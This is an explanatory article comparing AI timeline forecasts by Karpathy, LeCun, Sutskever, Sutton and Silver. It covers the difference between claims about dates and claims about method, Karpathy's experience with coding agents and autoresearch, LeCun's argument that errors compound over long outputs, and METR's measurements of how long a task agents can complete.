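# Longer-timeline and LLM-skeptical forecasts by former frontier lab figures

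## Who made these forecasts, and what exactly did they predict?

AI researchers use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The companies that build the most capable systems tend to give short timelines, often of only a few years. Several people who helped build those companies and have since left disagree. Some expect it to take longer. Others think that large language models, the technology on which the companies have staked most of their money, will not reach human-level intelligence however big they get. The best known of them are Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta. Their arguments are rather different, though headline writers tend to treat them as the same.

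Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They mostly train large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that have learned to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network is given an enormous amount of text and predicts what comes next at every point. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

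Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the choices behind a good score more likely. Karpathy told Patel that, for a maths problem, the model makes hundreds of attempts in parallel, a checker compares the final answers with the correct one, and training strengthens every step of the successful attempts, including the wrong turns. Kahn (2026) explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the score can also come from people, sometimes as just a thumbs up or thumbs down. Once training ends, the weights normally stay the same. A chatbot can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. It lacks what researchers call continual learning.

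An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Karpathy uses the word more strictly, for a system one could hire to do a job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, which causes much of the disagreement over dates.

### The people and the labs they left

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. He left in 2017 to lead Tesla's Autopilot work, returned after five years, and left again in 2024 to start an education company, Eureka Labs. He was therefore not working at a frontier lab when he told Patel that capable agents were about a decade away. The news site Observer reported that on 19 May 2026 he announced he had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, where he is to build a group that uses Claude, the company's language model, to speed up pretraining research.

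LeCun has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he planned to stay until the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) dates his departure to November, presumably because he announced it then. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change.

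Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and later co-founded OpenAI. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, before leaving in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts.

David Silver and Richard Sutton are both reinforcement learning researchers, and Silver was once Sutton's student. Silver was among DeepMind's first employees in 2010 and played a central part in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed his departure to Kahn in January 2026, and his new company is Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton fits the label of former lab figure least well, because he has been at the University of Alberta since 2003 and worked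 for DeepMind while there, in an Edmonton office that the company closed in 2023. He has since co-founded Oak Lab with another former student, Khurram Javed.

François Chollet, who left Google in 2024, is a critic of the method. He designed the ARC puzzles, which test how well a system copes with problems unlike those it has seen. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from it the same year, have both argued at length that AGI could come within a few years.

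These people held their views before they left their labs. Silver made his best-known remarks on the limits of language models in April 2025, on a podcast produced by Google DeepMind. Fortune reports that LeCun says his doubts had made him unpopular inside Meta.

### A claim about the date and a claim about the method

A date claim gives the number of years until AI reaches some level. A method claim is about whether language models can reach that level if the labs keep enlarging and training them, or whether it takes something else. Neither claim implies the other. Someone can call LLMs a dead end without expecting a long wait, because finding a new method and making it work might take three years or thirty. A long wait is also compatible with LLMs being the right approach, since a sound approach can still take a decade of engineering.

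Karpathy is the clearest example of a forecaster who combines a long timeline with a fairly conventional view of how AI will be built. Patel asked him whether systems in ten years would still resemble the transformer, the network design behind current LLMs. Karpathy replied that transformers did not exist ten years earlier, in 2015, but researchers were already training large neural networks by gradient descent. He would bet on about as much continuity over the next decade, with giant networks still trained in the same basic way and everything much bigger.

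Taken alone, this is weak evidence of what Karpathy thinks about language models in particular, since nearly everyone in the dispute trains neural networks by gradient descent. Karpathy himself pointed out that LeCun was doing it in 1989. His comments on one of his old projects at OpenAI are stronger evidence. He had worked on an agent meant to learn by trial and error to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks this was far too early. An agent that begins by hitting keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy thinks they have to get the language model first. He lists things that are still missing, including continual learning, but calls the problems tractable.

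Sutskever's forecast is close to the reverse. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the labs' current approach will go some distance and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knows how to build a system that would go all the way. He still gave a range of 5 to 20 years, and the near end is half of Karpathy's decade. He also allows that the companies could earn stupendous revenue even after their approach has stalled. Commercial success for LLMs would therefore not be evidence against him, which makes his forecast about the method harder to test.

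LeCun is much more certain that scaling LLMs will fail than he is about when human-level AI will arrive. He told The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that the plan of reaching superintelligence by training LLMs harder, on more synthetic data and with more human tutors, is "just never going to work". In 2026 he still rejected the belief that scale alone will deliver human-level AI, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He told Brown University (2026) that within five years the field might, at the very best, be convinced that it is on a good path. That implies a wait of more than five years, but he named no year by which he expects human-level AI.

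Sutton gives no date. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models are the wrong place to start because they learn to mimic people and have no goal in the world by which to tell a good action from a bad one. His pessimism is limited to that technology. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called his own, much more ambitious aim "within reach", given how fast computers have become.

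Javed's figure of five to ten years in that conversation refers to running a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts (parameters are roughly the weights), not to reaching AGI. Sutton supported it with Moore's law. If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, ten years bring 120/18 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100, which takes a 2,000-watt system down to 20 watts. Five years would bring a factor of only about 10, so the short end of Javed's range also depends on better algorithms.

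Silver's claim is about AI that exceeds human level. He argued that a system that learns from human text, and then from human approval, remains limited by what humans know, and that exceeding human knowledge will take another method. Someone could accept this and still expect LLMs to match a competent professional at most desk jobs.

The two claims are separate, so the same evidence can support one and contradict the other. If a language-model agent were successfully doing an intern's job in 2028, that would contradict Karpathy's date but support his view of the method.

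### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date and source | What he predicted | Years given | Calendar years (arithmetic) | Are language models enough? | Latest known revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025, Patel | An agent like "an employee or an intern that you would hire to work with you" | "about a decade" | About 2035 | As a base, yes; parts are still missing | Joined Anthropic in May 2026, calling the next few years of LLMs "especially formative" |
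| Sutskever | 25 November 2025, Patel | A system "which can learn as well as a human" and so becomes superhuman (Patel's wording, which Sutskever accepted) | "5 to 20" | Late 2030 to late 2045 | No | None known |
| LeCun | April 2026, Brown University | At best "on a good path towards human intelligence", without having reached it | "within five years" | Human level not before 2031 | No | None known |
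| Sutton | September 2025, Patel | Language models are "starting in the wrong place" | None | None | No | In 2026, to Sequoia Capital: language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" |
| Silver | April 2025, quoted by Kahn | Going "beyond what humans know" will need "a different type of method" | None | None | Not for superintelligence | Left to pursue that method; no date known |

Their forecast dates are closer together than their rhetoric suggests. Karpathy's 2035 falls well inside Sutskever's range. LeCun's earliest date, 2031, is within months of Sutskever's, although LeCun meant that the field could at best be on the right track by then, while Sutskever meant that the AI he was forecasting could arrive.

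The numbers are also less precise than they look in a table. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, but Karpathy and Sutskever attached no probabilities to their figures. Karpathy said he had averaged over his experience and that it "just feels like a decade". It is unclear whether Sutskever's five years is a serious possibility or an outer limit.

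### What would count as arrival

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy gave a decade as his answer to a question about agents, and he described an agent that could be hired as an intern. Patel titled the interview "AGI is still a decade away", but by AGI Karpathy means a system that can do any economically valuable task, including physical work, as well as a human or better. He keeps to this definition, which he remembers from OpenAI's early days. Most people have since dropped physical work from it, and Karpathy guesses that the work someone could do from home is 10% to 20% of the economy. He expects machines to take over much of the digital work first and the physical work some time later. AGI by his definition would therefore come after the intern, but he did not estimate how long after in that discussion.

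Sutskever's target is an ability to learn, which no list of jobs would capture. He notes that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data an LLM is trained on and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. A machine could meet his standard with less knowledge of law or chemistry than the chatbots of 2025 had. LeCun and Sutton use animals as benchmarks. LeCun considers reaching a dog's intelligence the hardest problem in AI, and Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

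Suppose that in 2032 companies can hire a system that does any remote job about as well as a decent employee and remembers its instructions, but still needs thousands of practice runs to learn an unfamiliar trade and cannot clear a table. A forecaster who defines AGI by knowledge work would say it had arrived. Karpathy would say that the AI intern he forecast had arrived three years early, but that AGI had not. Sutskever would object that the system needs thousands of practice runs, and LeCun that it cannot clear a table. All four could have agreed in 2025 about what machines would be able to do each year until then, and still have published forecast dates many years apart.

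## What did Karpathy predict in 2025, and what has he said since?

Patel published his interview with Karpathy on 17 October 2025. It opened with a popular industry slogan, that 2025 was "the year of agents". Karpathy thought it was more accurate to call this the decade of agents. He told Patel that he used Claude and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, every day and found them extremely impressive. But he thought nobody could yet give one the job of an employee, because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle images and sound well enough alongside text, couldn't operate a computer as an office worker does, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

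Part of the disagreement that followed was about the word "agent". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post with the same title as the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that Karpathy's definition was stricter than his own. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before. He defined an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and thought good coding agents of that kind had already arrived. He agreed that agents able to replace a person and keep learning would not arrive in 2025.

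### How he arrived at ten years

Karpathy reached his estimate of a decade by averaging his intuitions, which came from about 15 years in AI, watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He had no model with inputs that someone else could change, so it is hard to say how far later evidence should move the estimate, including evidence he has since supplied himself.

The history Karpathy gave Patel explains why his intuition leans towards caution. Researchers, he said, "kept trying to get the full thing too early". Around 2013, many of them began using reinforcement learning to train programs to play Atari games, and OpenAI did the same in its early years. Karpathy now calls this a misstep. He had doubts at the time because he wanted something like an accountant and couldn't see how playing games would lead to one. He also recalled a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer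 of neural networks, that AI would replace radiologists. Computer vision did become very good at reading images, but the number of radiologists is growing, since their work also involves patients and other messy tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a list of failed predictions can mislead if it leaves out the field's successes. He granted that reputable people keep predicting particular achievements too early, but he thought that AI as a whole, certainly since 2018, had advanced much faster than people generally expected. Both claims can be true, and someone who starts from the second will arrive at a shorter timeline than Karpathy's.

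Karpathy came closest to a calculation when he cited an experiment he had done a few years earlier. He rebuilt the network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to recognise digits, then tried to improve it using 33 years of later research. Modern algorithms alone halved its error rate. To go further, he had to use ten times as much training data, train for much longer and add techniques that keep a network from memorising its examples. He concluded that progress comes in roughly equal parts from data, hardware, software and algorithms, and that all of them have to improve together. He expects them all to keep improving over the coming decade, which he describes as "everything plus 20%", and to bring about as much change as the previous ten years did.

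Mowshowitz suspected that this was the fundamental disagreement. He found it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because investment had become enormous and AI was already helping to speed up AI research. He also doubted that everything has to improve together. He asked what a lab would get if it had to keep one ingredient, such as the network's architecture, as it was in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but could apply modern techniques and budgets to everything else. He didn't give an answer, but he clearly expected a model far better than GPT-3.

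Karpathy's experiment gives some support to this second objection, since better algorithms halved the error with the 1989 data unchanged. It doesn't help settle the first, because the speed of AI progress over the next decade depends partly on how much AI research AI can do. Karpathy's view on that question came from his own programming.

### What went wrong with nanochat

Just before the interview, Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. It took him a little over a month. In a post that Willison quotes, he had described Claude Code and Codex as "net unhelpful" for the project, and Patel asked him why.

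His example concerned how nanochat trains on eight graphics processors at once. Each one processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The eight then combine their results so that they all keep the same weights. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy had deliberately left it out and written his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The models kept suggesting the standard component anyway. They also added error handling he didn't need and used outdated functions. He could have cleaned it all up, but then, he said, the agents were "not net useful".

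They did better on work that was routine or easy to check. He let a model write some of the mostly boilerplate code for a report. A model also helped him rewrite nanochat's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He felt safe doing that because he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. For most of the project he used autocomplete. He typed the first few letters where the code belonged, and the model finished it.

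Patel was puzzled because the design ideas in nanochat had already appeared in research papers and perhaps in other people's code. Karpathy replied that the models have learned such ideas but can't fit them into a particular repository, with its own style and assumptions. So his remark that models are bad at code "that has never been written before" covered unusual arrangements of known ideas as well as new ones.

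This affects the predicted date because a common argument for short timelines depends on AI doing AI research. Once agents can write the code for new models, a lab could run a million of them in parallel to look for small improvements, and progress might become very fast. Patel observed that the agents seemed worst at the kind of code this would require. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

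It was one programmer's experience with one repository. Mowshowitz had noticed the same stubbornness in models and counted the episode as evidence for a longer timeline, but he presumed that Karpathy had very high standards and worked on problems unusually ill-suited to AI. The time scales also don't match, since Karpathy was supporting a ten-year forecast partly with the failings of products that companies replace several times a year.

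### Ten years as an optimistic forecast

The day after the interview appeared, Karpathy posted a long clarification. He called his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read in his Twitter feed, but still quite optimistic compared with those of a rising number of AI deniers and skeptics. In another line, quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

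Karpathy's multiplier mostly reflects whom he was comparing himself with. If ten years is five to ten times as long as the partygoers' forecast, they must expect AGI in one to two years. Mowshowitz wrote that those parties must be crazy. The people he followed mostly expected AGI in 4 to 10 years, which makes Karpathy's timeline between 1 and 2.5 times as long as theirs. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, even the forecasters associated with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, had moved to about 2029. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting AI that surpasses any human in any specialty by 2030, about five years away, so Karpathy's timeline is only about twice as long as Altman's.

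The post also described the decade as the time to AGI, which by Karpathy's definition includes physical work, whereas in the interview it was the time needed to build an agent that someone would hire as an intern. Mowshowitz had already noticed this ambiguity in the interview. A decade seemed "like an eternity" to him for agents but less strange for full AGI, and he guessed that Karpathy might not count anything as an agent unless it was essentially AGI.

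The two statements are consistent if the post meant AGI in the reduced sense, limited to digital work. An intern who could do any job that people do from home would come close to that. Under his full definition, the post would also predict capable robots by about 2035. That doesn't fit what Karpathy said later in *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), an interview with the podcast No Priors, where he expected physical work to lag behind because atoms are "a million times harder" than bits. The reduced sense therefore seems more likely, although he never said which he meant.

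Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree about how much of the economy the reduced sense leaves out. Karpathy put remote work at 10% to 20% of the economy. Mowshowitz, using rough figures from a chatbot, estimated that knowledge work makes up 60% of all work if mixed jobs are split in half. Assuming that it is worth twice as much as other work, he arrived at 75% of economic value: (60 × 2)/(60 × 2 + 40) = 0.75. The gap is so wide partly because they were counting different things. Mowshowitz's total includes a nurse's paperwork, but Karpathy would leave it out because nobody can do a nurse's whole job from home. The disagreement affects how much digital AGI would matter economically, but not the forecast date.

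### December 2025

Karpathy's complaint about coding agents was out of date within about two months. He told No Priors on 20 March 2026 that something had "flipped" in December. Before then, he wrote about 80% of his code himself and delegated the rest to agents. That split roughly reversed, and by March he was delegating much more than 80%. He didn't think he had typed a line of code since December. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Karpathy was also nervous about not being at the forefront of the field.

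He gave a fuller account at a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) is the write-up he published, which a language model produced from the transcript and he checked for mistakes. He said that for much of 2025, coding agents had been useful but needed frequent correction. During a break in December, he had more time to try the latest models. The code they wrote was fine, so he asked for larger pieces, and those were fine too. Eventually he couldn't remember when he had last corrected their code. He stopped thinking in lines of code and began to hand over whole features, with several agents working on different parts of a program at once.

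He didn't measure any of this, and he was working on side projects during a holiday, which may have been easier for the agents than nanochat. He has also become more forgiving of agents' failures, telling No Priors that they mostly feel like a "skill issue", meaning that the user hasn't yet found the right instructions or tools. Blaming the user for failures while crediting the agent for successes makes it hard to find out what agents still can't do. Even so, he had strong views about code quality and had said publicly in October that the industry was overselling these tools, so it would have been easier for him to keep saying that.

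Karpathy never predicted when coding agents would become useful. Their improvement in December therefore didn't strictly falsify his forecast, but it removed much of the evidence he had offered for it.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy went back to nanochat and cut its language model training code down to a single file of about 630 lines that runs on one graphics processor. He then had an agent improve the code and called the system autoresearch.

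Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes the procedure. A person writes a plain-text file of instructions for doing the research. The agent reads them, changes the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it if not. It can repeat this cycle overnight without supervision.

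*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. This check was important because a change that helps a tiny model during five minutes of training may be useless at any other size. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the system overnight on his own model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

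Karpathy hadn't expected it to work. He told No Priors that he had already tuned nanochat by hand, drawing on two decades of experience, and thought he had done it fairly well. But the agent found things he had missed. One was weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, which he had forgotten to apply to one part of the network. Others were settings that control how much the optimizer relies on past steps when making the next one. Changing one such setting can require changing others, so a program that can keep retesting them has an advantage over a person.

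These discoveries are useful but far from a new method. About one experiment in 35 led to an improvement, which is a good rate when an experiment takes five minutes and a computer can score it. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. Kahn reports that Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Kahn also points out that the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it runs on, so it was not improving itself.

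Autoresearch is also a different test from the one the agents had failed in October, when Karpathy wanted code arranged precisely to his own unusual design and only he could judge whether it was right. In March the agents started with working code, and their changes were judged by a single number. The stripped-down version also lacks the feature that had caused the trouble in his October example, because it runs on one processor and doesn't need to combine results from eight.

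Karpathy still found a case where the old weakness showed. He has spent years reducing language models to their simplest form, and his latest attempt, microGPT, fits into about 200 lines of Python. He told No Priors that he had asked an agent to write something equally simple and that it couldn't, though it could explain his version well once he had written it.

His view of where the labs are heading still changed a great deal. In October he had not expected AI research to accelerate itself soon, partly because agents were weak at writing new code. In March he wrote that every frontier lab would build something like autoresearch, and called it "the final boss battle". He acknowledged that a lab's code is vastly larger than his 630 lines, but thought the rest was "just engineering" and that it was going to work. He imagined swarms of agents tuning small models and trying the best ideas on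 larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if they liked.

### From outside the labs to Anthropic

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he wasn't sure he could improve on what the labs were already doing. By March 2026 he was less comfortable outside them. He told No Priors that a researcher who leaves a frontier lab no longer sees what is coming, and his judgment begins to drift. He also saw problems with working at a lab, where employees have a large financial stake in the company and feel pressure over what they say in public. He thought it might be best to alternate between working inside and outside the labs.

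Two months later he joined Anthropic, where his new group's job is to use Claude to speed up pretraining research, much like autoresearch on a far larger scale. He presumably thinks this can work soon enough to be worth his time. But someone who expects the work to take ten years might also want to start now, so the move isn't a new forecast.

Karpathy sounded more excited in an October 2026 post reported by Business Today, in which he grouped people by how they use AI. He wrote that around 6 billion people have barely touched a language model, and another 1 to 2 billion use free tools for things like simple research and writing. About 20 million, or roughly 0.25% of humanity, use the strongest commercial models professionally in programming and mathematics. He acknowledged that many people have no internal access to the most advanced systems. He wrote that a small group was feeling "the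 vertigo of the curve going vertical", and that work that would have taken some of the most experienced professionals years now takes weeks with advanced AI.

In the same post, Karpathy observed more cautiously that most professionals still see only a modest gain. He also identified checking as a new bottleneck, since thousands of agents working together produce more than people can check. His example was 722 AI-written manuscripts on frontier mathematics, which he thought might occupy mathematicians for a while.

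Karpathy's latest known forecast for AGI is still the decade he named in 2025. He didn't revise it on No Priors, and neither the summary of his Sequoia talk nor Business Today's account of the October post contains a new one. After being surprised in December and again in March, he probably wouldn't arrive at exactly the same number if he averaged out his intuitions again today. But he hasn't said so, and attributing a shorter timeline to him would be a guess.

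### Does skill at coding carry over to other work?

Karpathy's claim that coding agents were of little use to an expert programmer has failed. His prediction of a general digital employee remains largely untested, since it concerned 2035 and covered far more than code. He told Patel that call centres would be a good early case to watch, because the work is digital and each call resembles the last. Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people, who might each supervise five AIs. He would then wait another year or two before drawing conclusions, in case the companies had to rehire.

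Karpathy has since used an agent for tasks outside programming. In January 2026 he told it that he thought he had Sonos speakers at home. In about three prompts, it searched his network, found them, looked up how to control them and played music in his study. The agent, which he calls Dobby, went on to run his lights, heating, pool and security camera, replacing six apps. This is the sort of computer use he had found lacking in October 2025. But he said on the No Priors podcast that he hadn't given Dobby access to his email or calendar, mainly because of security and privacy concerns.

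Memory has improved less. In October, Karpathy named continual learning as one of the things an employable agent would need. Dobby runs on software with a better memory system than most agents have by default, but Karpathy later said the science of changing a model's weights after training without damaging its other abilities was still undeveloped.

A larger uncertainty is whether a model that gets better at code gets better at everything else. Karpathy thinks this happens a little, but not to a satisfying degree. He told No Priors that working with an agent feels like talking to a brilliant PhD student who has programmed all his life and to a ten-year-old at the same time. When asked for a joke, a leading chatbot will answer that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up, the same joke it told three or four years earlier. In that time, models became able to work for hours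 on a programming task, but nobody trained them to be funnier.

His explanation is that labs can improve models at any task they can score. Tests show whether a program works, which gives reinforcement learning a signal to train on. In his Sequoia summary, Karpathy adds that labs also have to want the improvement. His rough formula is that a model's ability at a task rises with how easily a computer can verify the result, how much attention the lab gave the task in training, how much data there is and how much money is at stake. On this view, GPT-4 may have improved at chess more because its training data included extra chess games than because it became more intelligent in general.

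Even within software, the agents can lack the judgment an employer would want. Karpathy built an app, MenuGen, that produces pictures of the dishes on a menu. Customers logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payments company, and the agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address. This looked plausible, but plenty of people use different addresses for the two. A person had to notice the problem and insist on a permanent ID for each user.

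A less fundamental explanation for coding's lead over other work is that code is text, and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an agent has changed. Karpathy contrasted this with slides, which are visual and have no such tools until someone builds them. Building them would be ordinary product development and might take only a few years. Patel wasn't convinced that this explained everything. His friend Andy Matuschak, a researcher, had tried many ways of getting models to write good flashcard questions, including examples and further training, and was never satisfied with the results. Flashcards are also text, but there is no quick test of whether a question is good. Karpathy admitted that he didn't have a very good answer to Patel's objection.

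Labs may be able to build a digital intern even if skill at coding doesn't carry over to other work. By Karpathy's own formula, a lab could take office jobs one at a time, building practice tasks for each and a way to score them, as long as the work is valuable enough to pay for it. Bookkeeping would presumably come early, since a lab can check whether accounts balance. Jobs whose results are a matter of taste, or only become clear after a year, would take longer. If most of what employers want from an intern is work like that, his ten-year forecast could still be about right.

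## Do small errors keep AI agents from long tasks?

An office worker's tasks can last for days, which would give an agent many chances to make a mistake. If one mistake can ruin the result, even a very low error rate becomes a serious problem once the task is long enough. LeCun uses this idea to argue that language models will never be reliable in their present form, and Karpathy uses it to explain why it takes years to turn an impressive demonstration into a product people can depend on.

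### LeCun's formula

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and choose each one based on all the text so far, including their own. LeCun pictures the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, where only some branches lead to correct answers. If each token has probability e of leaving the correct branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

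With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun made this argument in a Twitter thread, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He accepted that training can lower the error rate but thought it could never eliminate the problem. He proposed a model that is as fluent as an LLM but not autoregressive. He still held this view in September 2025, when he told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

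The formula is only right if errors are independent and a model that has left the correct branches can never return. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself because its training would pull it back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra, but asks whether the two assumptions hold for trained models that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output.

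Even a modest ability to recover from errors greatly improves an agent's chance of being on track late in a long task. Suppose an agent goes wrong at 1% of its steps, but then has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. In the long run, errors and repairs balance, so the share of time p that the agent is on track satisfies 0.01 × p = 0.2 × (1 − p). That gives p = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, whether the agent has taken a thousand steps or a million.

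Some mistakes can't be undone, though, such as sending an email with an error in it. If an agent made a mistake on 1% of steps and couldn't repair 1% of those mistakes, its chance of success would still decline exponentially, as LeCun argued, but at a hundredth of the speed. It would have roughly a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a permanent error, and a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. A model discussing a chess game may wrongly write that a player has lost a queen, then analyse the rest of the game as if the queen were gone.

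Independence matters because an average error rate can hide big differences between tasks. If a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half, its average error rate is 1%. But at 1,000 tokens it succeeds half the time, because it gets all the easy tasks right and practically none of the others.

Real agents behave somewhat like this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on each of its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If random slips at a uniform rate were the main cause of failure, nearly all of these tasks would have had both successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's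 data for many models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that a model's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

LeCun could reply that the successful agents just have a very small e. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens per task and succeeds half the time would need an unrecoverable error rate of about one token in 144,000. But if training can make e that small, it might also make it ten times smaller, and the agent could then write ten times as much at the same reliability. Under the formula, the length of task an LLM can do therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls, which is also what Karpathy's argument is about.

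### Karpathy's march of nines

Around 2014, Karpathy had a near-perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car. When he spoke to Patel more than ten years later, he still didn't consider self-driving solved. He called the progress from a good demo to a solved problem a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine takes it to 99% and the third to 99.9%, and each takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. The experience left him "very unimpressed by demos", and he told Patel it had also influenced his AI timelines.

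People often say self-driving has progressed slowly because a crash can do so much harm. Karpathy thinks mistakes in much software are just as serious. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. He pointed out that a coding agent would produce seven years' worth of output in much less time, so an equally low error rate would still cause frequent failures. Karpathy added that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, while software in general has far more ways to go wrong.

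Patel then argued that the comparison was too pessimistic. Much of the work on self-driving went into giving cars basic perception and common sense, such as understanding when someone waves them on. He said current models already have these abilities, so using these models in a new profession might be like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of the early work the models would save. He said they still had many gaps and didn't generalise automatically.

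He did agree that software is cheaper to deploy. Adding a robotaxi means buying another car, while running another copy of a model costs relatively little. Agents also don't usually have to react as quickly as a driver, so they can use larger models. But he expected laws, insurance and public attitudes to slow the deployment of agents too. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for AI agents.

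He also rejected the idea that self-driving had taken a decade, because it wasn't finished. In October 2025 Waymo still had few cars. He believed it was losing money on them and that remote staff helped out more than passengers might expect. "In some sense, we haven't actually removed the person," he said, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Patel's new-city comparison looks more plausible after the sharp improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025. However, coding isn't a typical case, because the labs have trained their models hardest on it.

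If each nine takes the same amount of work and the amount of work done each year stays constant, failures fall tenfold at regular intervals. That is exponential progress, so equal work per nine doesn't by itself imply a long wait. One company working on cars gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, but whether agents are improving faster has to be measured separately.

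### How METR measures long tasks

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, usually from the average time of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the professional's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

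AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, discusses a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single long task.

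| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 min | 1 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min |
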